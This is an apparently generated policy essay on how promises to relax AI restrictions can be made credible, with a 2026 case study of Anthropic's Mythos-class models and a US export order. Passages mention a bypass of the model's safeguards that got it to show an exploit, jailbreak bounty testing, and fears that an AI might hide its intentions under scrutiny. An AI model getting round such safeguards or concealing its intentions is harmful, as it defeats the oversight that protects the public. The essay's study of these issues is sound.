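# Institutional designs for credible conditional relaxation of AI restrictions

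## What it means to relax an AI restriction on stated conditions

An AI restriction is a rule or commitment that limits the development, release, export or use of an AI system. A government can forbid the export of a model, or cap the computing power that developers may use to train one. A company can keep a finished model to itself, or offer it only to customers it has vetted.

Conditional relaxation means imposing a restriction and stating in advance what would loosen it. The stated condition is called a relaxation condition, and meeting it may loosen the restriction or end it. A condition that ends the restriction is also a termination condition, a distinction that Finke (2026) drew for treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A ban with no such condition is not conditional in this sense, and neither is a restriction that whoever imposed it may lift at will, even if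 they fully intend to.

### An example from software security

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model could help attackers use those flaws to break into computers, but it could also help defenders fix them first. So the company withholds the model from the public, gives access to the people who maintain the most widely used software, and promises a general release once they have patched the most serious flaws it finds.

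Most of this happened in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic kept a model named Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a group of large firms and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) is Anthropic's description of the arrangement. The promise about patching is invented. Anthropic instead tied a wider release to better safeguards for detecting and blocking the model's most dangerous outputs.

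Still, the patching figures Anthropic publishes show how much the wording of such a promise would matter. Openwall (2026), a site that carries discussion of open-source security, reproduced the count for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 97. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 5,087 flaws reported and 629 patched. The share patched had doubled, from about 6 to about 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws still open had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. A company that had promised release once a certain share was patched would be getting closer to its condition, while one that had promised release once open flaws fell below a certain number would be getting further away.

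The share of flaws patched is an imperfect measure of protection, even when only the most severe flaws are counted. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026, 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity had patches. This is probably an undercount, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Human checking also limited how quickly flaws were reported, so hiring more checkers would increase the number reported and, for a while, lower the share patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. A patch protects people only once they install it, which is often long after the maintainer releases it.

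### Why restrict first and relax later

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner observes that training the best AI model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper fast once somebody has reached it. Often only a couple of years pass between needing a world-class computing cluster for a task and running it on a gaming chip in a laptop. Helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so that ability will eventually spread. A restriction can lengthen the time before it does. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer and would use it for defensive work, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, building better security tools and planning for recovery from attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges adaptation as a complement to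 limits on what AI systems can do.

This argument holds only for a limited time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If defenders need two years, one company's restraint cannot give them that long. Toner argues that an indefinite restriction on everybody fares no better, because enforcers would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. It argues that more extraordinary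 interventions need stronger justification. This is a serious objection to sweeping state controls, but a much weaker one to a short restriction that a company places on its own model.

Toner confines the adaptation argument to misuse by people. When the fear is that humans will lose control of AI systems, the reason for delay is that safety research takes time. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, roughly calculates how much delay is worthwhile. Delay would postpone the benefits of a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), which might prevent many deaths and other catastrophes. Carlsmith puts an individual's background risk of death at 0.75 per cent a year, and the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile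 if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose risk one counts. Carlsmith finds it easy to believe that delay would achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

The inputs to this calculation are guesses, but its structure implies that a restriction is worth keeping only while the extra time reduces the danger enough to outweigh what is lost by waiting. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against very high absolute standards for lifting a restriction, such as a formal proof of safety.

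### What each side wants from a stated exit

The developer that forgoes sales, the customers who go without, and often defenders bear a restriction and want it to end. *Sovereign by necessity*, a 2026 paper on export controls, points out that defenders in allied countries need automated discovery of software flaws, one of the capabilities that justify restriction. Access now may be worth more to a national security agency or a power company than a general release next year, which is a reason to let a condition loosen a restriction in part. Other people will wait if they believe the wait is finite. The software developer Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, quoted Anthropic’s goal of eventually letting its users deploy such models in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* and wrote, "I can live with that."

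Those who fear the risk don't want the restriction to end early, and a written condition gives them something to cite when commercial or political pressure for release builds. A credible exit may also help get the restriction adopted in the first place. Carlsmith argues that a proposal for restraint is less likely to be adopted if it lacks a serious plan for approving the next stage of development.

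A promise to relax an AI restriction on stated conditions has to be believable to both sides. This is hard because of time inconsistency, which means that a promise that is best to make today may no longer be best to keep when the time comes. A commitment device penalizes the one who made the promise for breaking it, or makes breaking it impossible.

### If-then commitments mostly tighten

AI policy already has a standard form for such promises. Holden Karnofsky (2024) set it out in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, and if necessary development, until they are.

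In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky calls this a tripwire. The imagined person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y has two parts. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor store the model. Since a direct test would mean making weapons, developers run easier tests and can act when the results suggest the tripwire is near.

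Conditional commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree on them. Someone who expects the capability next year expects to have to act on the promise soon, while a sceptic expects to pay for some testing and little else. The same should hold for relaxing restrictions. An optimist and a pessimist about patching could both sign a condition that releases the flaw-finding model once patching reaches a given level, even if they expect that to happen at different times.

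Broadly, an if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition occurs, whether the action tightens or loosens restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Most of them tighten restrictions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found that nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The condition for resuming usually came in an "until" clause. Microsoft would pause until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", and Amazon would hold a model back until it had found and implemented appropriate additional safeguards. Each company would judge for itself whether it had done enough. xAI's condition was easier to check, since it would accept deployment if its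 model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark.

All twelve policies, however, provided for their own revision, so a company could always loosen its restriction by rewriting it, without meeting any stated condition for relaxation. Some appear to have done so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

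Karnofsky describes one condition that loosens restrictions, an "escape clause" under which a developer may stop keeping its commitments if somebody who does not share them is close to building a more capable model. A rival's progress triggers this clause, even though the danger is no lower than before. Under wording that METR suggested, the developer would say openly that its work was no longer safe. The patching condition differs because it is met when the world has become better able to cope. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen, since tight control of DNA synthesis and other key materials might make some weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. But the example commitment has no clause that would loosen the safeguards if that happened.

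### Six questions to ask of any design

A promise to relax can look firm and still leave most of the decision open. Six questions show where the openings are.

1. What is the condition? It can be a state of the world, such as 90 per cent of critical flaws patched. It can also be a property of the model's safeguards, a date, or something another company or state does.
2. Who judges it? The developer wants to sell the model and the maintainers have to live with the flaws, so they may read the same figures differently. A regulator or outside panel may read them differently again.
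3. On what evidence? The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side that bears the burden. If nobody can tell how many users have installed the patches, the model stays locked away when the burden lies on the developer, and comes out when it lies on the developer's critics.
4. What is the default, meaning what happens to the restriction if nobody decides anything? A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so inaction ends the restriction. Without such a clause, inaction usually preserves it.
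5. Does relaxation follow automatically? Once the judge finds that the facts satisfy the condition, the restriction may loosen at once, or an official or executive may still have to agree, and may refuse.
6. Can anyone reverse it? Access through a hosted service can come with identity checks, logging and revocation, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes for the most capable systems. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publication. A snapback, a rule that restores a lifted restriction quickly and without a new agreement, is therefore of use for hosted access and of very little use for published weights.

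A long-standing rule in the software industry answers all six questions. By convention, as Anthropic explains in its own policy, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The condition is a date, which anyone can check, and the only evidence needed is the day of discovery or of the patch. Publication is the default, requires no further decision, and can't be undone. The finder and the maintainer need very little trust in each other. The drawback is that the details may come out before users are safe.

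Five designs are meant to make a promise of relaxation believable, and they differ mainly in which of the six questions they address. Criteria written in advance fix the condition and the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. An independent review body makes the judgement in place of the authority that imposed the restriction and the parties subject to it. Scheduled reassessment sets a date for a new decision, and a sunset clause, if included, also changes the default so that the restriction expires unless renewed. Delegated power lets an agency alter a threshold without new legislation. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission can use delegated acts to change non-essential parts of a law, subject to objection by Parliament or Council. Under reciprocal if-then commitments, a company or state loosens or tightens its own restriction according to what its counterpart does.

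## Why a promise to relax may not be kept

All five designs respond to time inconsistency, the problem that an authority may already have what it wanted from a promise to relax a restriction by the time the promise falls due. The economists Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that this problem can defeat even an honest and well-informed government.

### Time inconsistency

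Economists who wanted governments to follow fixed rules used to face the objection that discretion should never do worse than a rule, because an official with discretion can follow a good rule anyway and depart from it when circumstances change.

Kydland and Prescott found the flaw in this reasoning. People act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. An official who decides afresh tomorrow treats today's actions as finished, and so ignores how the expected policy shaped them. They call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already done and that officials will keep choosing in the same way. In their two-period model, the consistent policy is also the best one only if people's early decisions don't respond to the later policy, or if those decisions make no difference to society. Otherwise, the government would do better to follow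 a plan that it will later want to abandon.

Their main application was inflation, where doing what seems best at each moment produces higher prices and no less unemployment. Two smaller examples are closer to AI restrictions. Suppose it is best that nobody builds houses on a flood plain, and the government says it will not build dams there. People know that once the houses are standing, the government will want to protect them, so they build, and then the government builds the dams. The second example is patents. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but if governments acted on that each time, inventors would expect no protection and few would bother to invent.

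Like the patent office, an authority that promises to relax an AI restriction once developers have built good safeguards can still keep the restriction, or ask for more safeguards, after they have done so. The authority may also vow never to relax the restriction without safeguards but, like the government with the flood plain, give way if enough businesses make plans that depend on the restricted system.

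Kydland and Prescott stress that their case against giving officials discretion does not depend on officials being "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the time-consistency problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* explains that the idea has since spread well beyond inflation to other areas, including bank regulation and taxes.

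Another argument for binding officials assumes that they act in their own interest. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* attributes it to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that a central bank with discretion will create too much inflation because it gains revenue by creating money. Officials in charge of AI restrictions also have their own interests, which can push them toward keeping the restrictions or relaxing them.

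### Relaxing too late and relaxing too early

Drug approval is an example of an authority erring towards keeping a restriction. A regulator can approve a drug that harms people or hold back one that would have saved lives. People harmed by an approved drug can usually find out what happened and who approved it. When patients die while a useful drug is still under review, most people blame the disease. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial.

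The blogger Scott Alexander describes the result in *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). American medicines are safe and relatively effective, but approval costs so much that only a trickle of new ones arrives each year. Alexander puts the deaths from unnecessary delay in the hundreds of thousands. That number is open to dispute, but the incentives would lead one to expect errors on the side of delay. Alexander adds that people who fear AI could destroy the world might welcome a regulator with this bias. A developer deciding whether to trust that regulator's promise to relax restrictions would not welcome it.

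The flaw-finding model from the previous section would put an official in a similar position. If the official allows a general release and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, investigators can trace the attack back to the release. But if the model stays restricted and criminals get in through a flaw it would have found, people will blame the criminals, or perhaps the hospital. This difference in blame is smaller when the people denied access know it and can organise, as AIDS activists did when they pressed for faster access to drugs in the late 1980s. Security teams that have been refused the model are in that position, but most of the people whom some later medical use of AI would save are not.

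Pressure to relax a restriction early comes from those who lose while it lasts, such as developers, who know roughly how much they are losing in sales. Nora Belrose, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI progress in countries outside a pause would limit how long the pause could last. As those countries caught up, political pressure would mount to lift it as soon as possible, making it hard to lift gradually. Belrose also expected the timing to become a culture-war issue, almost unconnected to the state of safety research. If so, officials could relax the restriction too early or too late, depending on which side was winning.

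### A worked example

Invented figures show how the same official can refuse to relax a restriction after the developer has met the condition for relaxation, but agree to relax it before then. Suppose relaxation brings society a benefit of 50, and an accident afterwards would do harm of 2,000. The probability of an accident is 1 per cent if the developer has met the condition and 5 per cent if not. The official who decides gets credit for a fifth of the benefit and blame for all of the expected harm. Before the developer has met the condition, someone who wants the restriction gone also offers the official a political favour worth 100.

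| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | 50 | 50 |
| Expected harm | 20 | 100 |
| **Society's net gain from relaxing** | **30** | **−50** |
| Official's credit | 10 | 10 |
| Political favour | 0 | 100 |
| Official's blame | 20 | 100 |
| **Official's net gain from relaxing** | **−10** | **+10** |

If the condition is met, relaxing the restriction would gain society 30 but cost the official 10, so the official keeps it. The official does relax it when the condition is unmet, gaining 10 while society loses 50.

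A penalty above 10 for breaking the promise corrects both failures. Keeping a restriction whose condition the developer has met then leaves the official worse off than relaxing it, and the favour no longer makes up for relaxing early. These figures happen to give the same threshold in both cases. If the favour were worth 300, only a penalty above 210 would stop the official from relaxing early. The penalty must also be larger if outsiders can't reliably tell whether the official broke the promise. If they notice half the time, it has to be twice as large.

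Pressure to relax can help in this model. If the same favour were on offer before and after the developer met the condition, any value between 10 and 90 would lead the official to relax at the right time. A favour of that size would outweigh the fear of blame when the risk is 1 per cent, but not when it is 5 per cent. This is a reason to be wary of shielding the decision from everyone who wants the restriction to end.

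How a promise is likely to fail also depends on who decides whether to relax the restriction. A developer that restricts its own model collects the revenue from release directly. Suppose it would earn 100 and expects to pay half the cost of any accident. Releasing the model before the developer's condition is met is then worth 50 to the developer (100 minus 5 per cent of 1,000), although society still loses 50. Unless something else changes the incentives, companies are therefore likely to break promises about their own models by releasing them early, while regulators are likely to break theirs by delaying.

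So far the problem comes from the official's private interests, as in Brennan and Buchanan's argument. Removing those interests would not be enough, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. Suppose relaxation brings society 120 instead of 50, and the official cares only about society. Relaxing is worth 100 if the developer has met the condition and 20 if it hasn't, so the official will relax either way. The developer expects this and doesn't pay for the safeguards. Society gets 20, when it could have had 100 minus the cost of the safeguards. Getting the better result would require an official who can refuse to relax when the condition is unmet, even though relaxing would then benefit society.

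### Why doubt discourages preparation

Meeting a condition for relaxation usually costs money. Suppose it costs a firm 40, and relaxation is worth 100 to the firm. (Relaxation may be worth less to society, because some of the firm's new customers would otherwise have bought from its rivals.) The firm will invest only if it thinks the authority is more than 40 per cent likely to keep its promise. At 30 per cent, it would be spending 40 for an expected return of 30.

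This assumes that the authority never relaxes before the condition is met. If it might, the firm cares about how much meeting the condition improves its chances. A firm that expects relaxation with a probability of 90 per cent if it meets the condition, and 60 per cent if it doesn't, improves its chances by 30 percentage points, which again isn't enough to justify investing. If relaxation will come anyway, the firm has no reason to invest. An authority that nearly always relaxes can therefore get as little preparation as one that almost never does.

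Doubt about the promise can also be self-fulfilling. If firms don't believe it, they don't build the safeguards, and the condition stays unmet. Officials may then conclude that the industry was never serious about safety. When a rival's progress or a change of government finally leads officials to lift the restriction, the risk is still 5 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to people who would have to prepare in other ways. Volunteers who maintain software have less reason to hurry out patches for a release if they think it will never happen, or will happen next month regardless. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, since many would fix serious flaws anyway.

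### Could a pause on AI become indefinite?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause on advanced AI might never end. Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed and predictable end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with no regulation.

Barnett's historical evidence is a set of moratoria, some of which ended quickly and some of which lasted. Those that ended quickly were the 1974 voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous), and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. Those that lasted were the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which states later wrote into the 1963 treaty, and the various national moratoria on human cloning and human germline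 editing.

Six cases chosen as illustrations can't establish a rate, and the nuclear case is less clear-cut than the list suggests, since the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Barnett's argument also has to account for the stronger opposition an AI pause would face. A pause would cost some of the world's largest companies a great deal of money, and they would lobby to end it. By contrast, few powerful groups lose much from a ban on human cloning, and states that gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere could still test underground.

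Barnett's examples are better here because they involve an established industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium, which became part of a programme to close all of the country's nuclear plants. Building nuclear plants has remained legal in the United States, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Barnett argues that this is partly because regulators could keep tightening their requirements. An indefinite pause on AI could likewise come from an extended temporary measure or very strict rules, as well as from an outright ban.

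Barnett expects extension by default for two further reasons. First, many people who worry about AI fear that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. If regulators demand proof that this isn't happening, Barnett doubts that developers could supply it within decades. Second, chips keep improving during a pause, so when it ends developers can suddenly train much more powerful systems, a problem known as compute overhang. A longer pause makes for a bigger jump, which officials will be more nervous about allowing. In the worked example, the risk of relaxing stayed fixed once the developer had met the condition, but Barnett argues that it may rise while officials wait.

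If the condition for relaxing restrictions is a proof that nobody can produce, an authority can keep its promise and still never relax them. The remedy for that is a better condition, whereas a penalty is the remedy when officials ignore a condition that developers have met. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger says he thinks a long pause is necessary because we have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe. On that view, a long pause is a failure only if it continues after people have learned how.

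David Manheim, who favours a moratorium, accepted part of Barnett's case. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. This reply depends on everyone agreeing, and officials who fear blame have a reason to keep disagreeing. Manheim also thought most people who are pessimistic about AI are open to evidence that particular systems are safe, which would help if officials could see and use that evidence.

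Alexander's own reply, which resembles Toner's point about enforcement, is that a pause would have to be temporary because the public won't put up with a ban that reaches their laptops. But he isn't fully reassured, and notes that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California had more or less banned building houses.

Carlsmith, who supports restraint, gives figures that support the same conclusion. On one estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leading developer pauses and research elsewhere continues at that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research would probably slow during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that an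 international pause could plausibly hold for a few years, but that the difficulty of restricting research may be fatal to one meant to last decades.

If Carlsmith is right, a restriction that officials refuse to lift may stop working anyway. That would be a bad way for it to end, because nobody would have checked whether the conditions for lifting it were met, and developers who had ignored the rules would benefit first. Carlsmith would prefer continued restraint at each new level of capability to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet realistic standards at each level before moving to the next, and regulators could adjust these standards if unapproved projects were catching up. This seems sensible, but developers may still not trust regulators' promises, because they may not be able to tell an adjustment from a broken promise.

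In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. In many of his models, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because safety work goes fastest once researchers have the real system to study. One risk he lists is a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent.

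Bostrom suggests two ways a planned launch could be postponed repeatedly. The first is that people tend to give far too much weight to costs that are about to arrive, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Decision-makers therefore postpone the launch when its date comes, and do the same on the next date. Delay can also repeat without any weakness of will if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick. Waiting a few decades suits them, and by then others have replaced them, whom waiting also suits. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

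The risk that a pause lasts too long depends on the kind of pause. A leading developer that pauses to take extra precautions can do so only until a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if it comes from technical judgement. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else. The case for a credible way to end restrictions is strongest for these bans, because they could do the most about a global danger and competition can't end them.

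In one of Bostrom's models, which is directly relevant to relaxation conditions, researchers repeatedly test a system as they make it safer, and the tests are informative but unreliable. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

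Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead* (2026), reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith considers leaving out future people a glaring moral omission, and thinks Bostrom's figure for the yearly risk of death, 2.5 per cent, is too high. With a lower figure, fewer people die during a pause, so a longer one is worthwhile. But this disagreement is about how long the restriction should last, and both sides want it to end at some point.

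Pauses have entered ordinary politics. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to impose a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht expects such efforts to fail and to worsen the politics of AI. If that is right, the more likely problem is that legislators never adopt a long pause.

### Commitment devices and their price

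Four main types of commitment device could hold the official in the worked example to the promise.

A law can oblige an agency to relax a restriction once the condition is met, and allow a developer to sue if it doesn't. The agency then faces a real penalty that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. But a badly chosen condition stays in force until the legislature changes it, and legislatures are slow. A law also binds the agency much better than it binds the legislature, which can repeal it.

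Relying on reputation leaves an authority more flexibility. It can still depart from a promise if the facts demand it, but firms will then stop preparing for its next one. This deters a breach only if outsiders can see it and the authority cares enough about later promises. A developer facing one very valuable release may not care enough. Outside reviewers could criticise Anthropic and three other companies for retreating from their pause commitments, but could not penalise them.

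An authority can delegate the decision to someone whose incentives differ from its own, much as the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The delegate can still respond to new evidence, but the authority gives up its own judgement and is stuck with the delegate's biases if it chooses badly.

An automatic rule, such as a sunset clause or a threshold that ends the restriction once a measurement passes it, requires no later decision to relax, so it leaves the least room for fear of blame or political favours. A bare promise to review is much weaker. Governments agreed to reassess the moratorium on commercial whaling by 1990, and it is still in force. The drawback of automatic rules is that they cannot account for anything their drafters left out.

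A commitment can be too strong. In the worked example, suppose the developer has met the condition, but new evidence puts the risk of an accident at 4 per cent instead of 1. Relaxing would now bring society a benefit of 50 and an expected harm of 80, so the official ought to break the promise. Relaxing would also leave the official 70 worse off (10 in credit minus 80 in blame). If the penalty for keeping the restriction is 40, the official will accept it and keep the restriction, and society avoids a net loss of 30. If the penalty is 100, the official will relax. If we consider only the official's decision, 40 is the ideal penalty, because it equals the part of the benefit for which the official gets no credit. The official will then keep the restriction whenever the risk is above 2.5 per cent, which is also when keeping it is best for society. Nobody could calculate the penalty so exactly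 for a real AI system, but a promise that is impossible to break is the right choice only if the people making it are very sure of the condition.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when an official departed from them, and institutions that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate the rules for economic policy and that these take effect only after two years. An emergency exception helps when the evidence changes, but whoever decides what counts as an emergency regains some discretion. The two-year delay is harder to apply to AI. If rivals match a restricted model within a year, as Anthropic expected, a rule that takes two years to change could still be in force long after the restriction had stopped protecting anyone.

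## Restrictions lifted at discretion: Anthropic's Mythos-class models in 2026

Anthropic restricted its own Mythos-class models in April 2026 and lifted the restriction on June 9. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed another restriction on the models, which it withdrew on June 30. Neither had committed in advance to a precise condition for lifting its restriction, so the case gives a baseline for judging the five designs.

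### Anthropic's own restriction

Anthropic never planned to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted eventually to offer all its users other models of the same class, meaning models of about the same ability. In April, it wrote that it first had to "make progress" on its safeguards, and that it would refine new ones on a less dangerous model. It did not say how much progress would be enough, how anyone would measure it, or who besides Anthropic would judge.

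Anthropic's wording then grew stricter. On May 22, it wrote that it needed "far stronger safeguards" and that no company yet had good enough ones. Six days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), it reported "swift progress" and planned a wide release within weeks. On June 2, Anthropic still said that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later, it announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

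Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. In Claude Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. They pass these requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, went only to vetted organisations that already had Mythos Preview, so the public got most of the model's abilities but not its hacking skills.

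Anthropic described its evidence in more detail than it had described its condition for lifting the restrictions. Participants in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours searching for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

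That is a sensible standard. If Anthropic had published it in April, along with how much testing a model had to withstand, outsiders could have argued about whether the institute's partial success counted as a failure. Instead, Anthropic alone decided that it did not.

Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the release, so the short time between "yet to develop" and "robust enough" doesn't prove haste. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, said it was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public just over a week earlier, though nothing suggests that the filing determined the release date. Still, the condition was too vague for anyone to show whether Anthropic had released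 the model too early.

### The Commerce Department's order

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

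Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

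Officials later told reporters that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

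In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it because they had access to the models it compared. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, which would mean that officials changed their minds within three days.

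Lutnick's letter, which the press published on June 16, included no condition for relaxing the licence requirement. Two days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to ask him what specific criteria would lead him to rescind the requirement, when he would decide, and who in the administration had the final say. The full list of questions is in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

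### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily in the first days after the order. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if the concern was who might use the models, because officials knew who was on the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

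On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had examined the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

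Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick cited a shorter list of promises: to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

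Nobody had publicly named any of this beforehand as the condition for lifting the controls. Anthropic could guess that it had to deal with the bypass, because officials had told it about one, but it could not know whether it had to block 90 per cent of attempts or 99. CAISI's favourable opinion covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones, so it can't explain why controls that were necessary on June 12 were no longer necessary on June 30. The promises of joint research and early access go far beyond fixing one bypass.

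Several explanations fit these facts. The new classifier may have removed the danger, or officials may have concluded that the danger had never been great. They may also have wanted the promises or given in to pressure. When Lutnick partly reopened access on June 26, Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the original concerns. Another developer trying to learn from the episode would need to know which explanation is right.

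### Objections to the order

Two days after the government imposed the restrictions, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift them. They knew the subject well, but some also had a stake in the decision. For instance, at least one signatory worked at Nvidia, which was a partner in Anthropic's restricted programme and had just lost its access.

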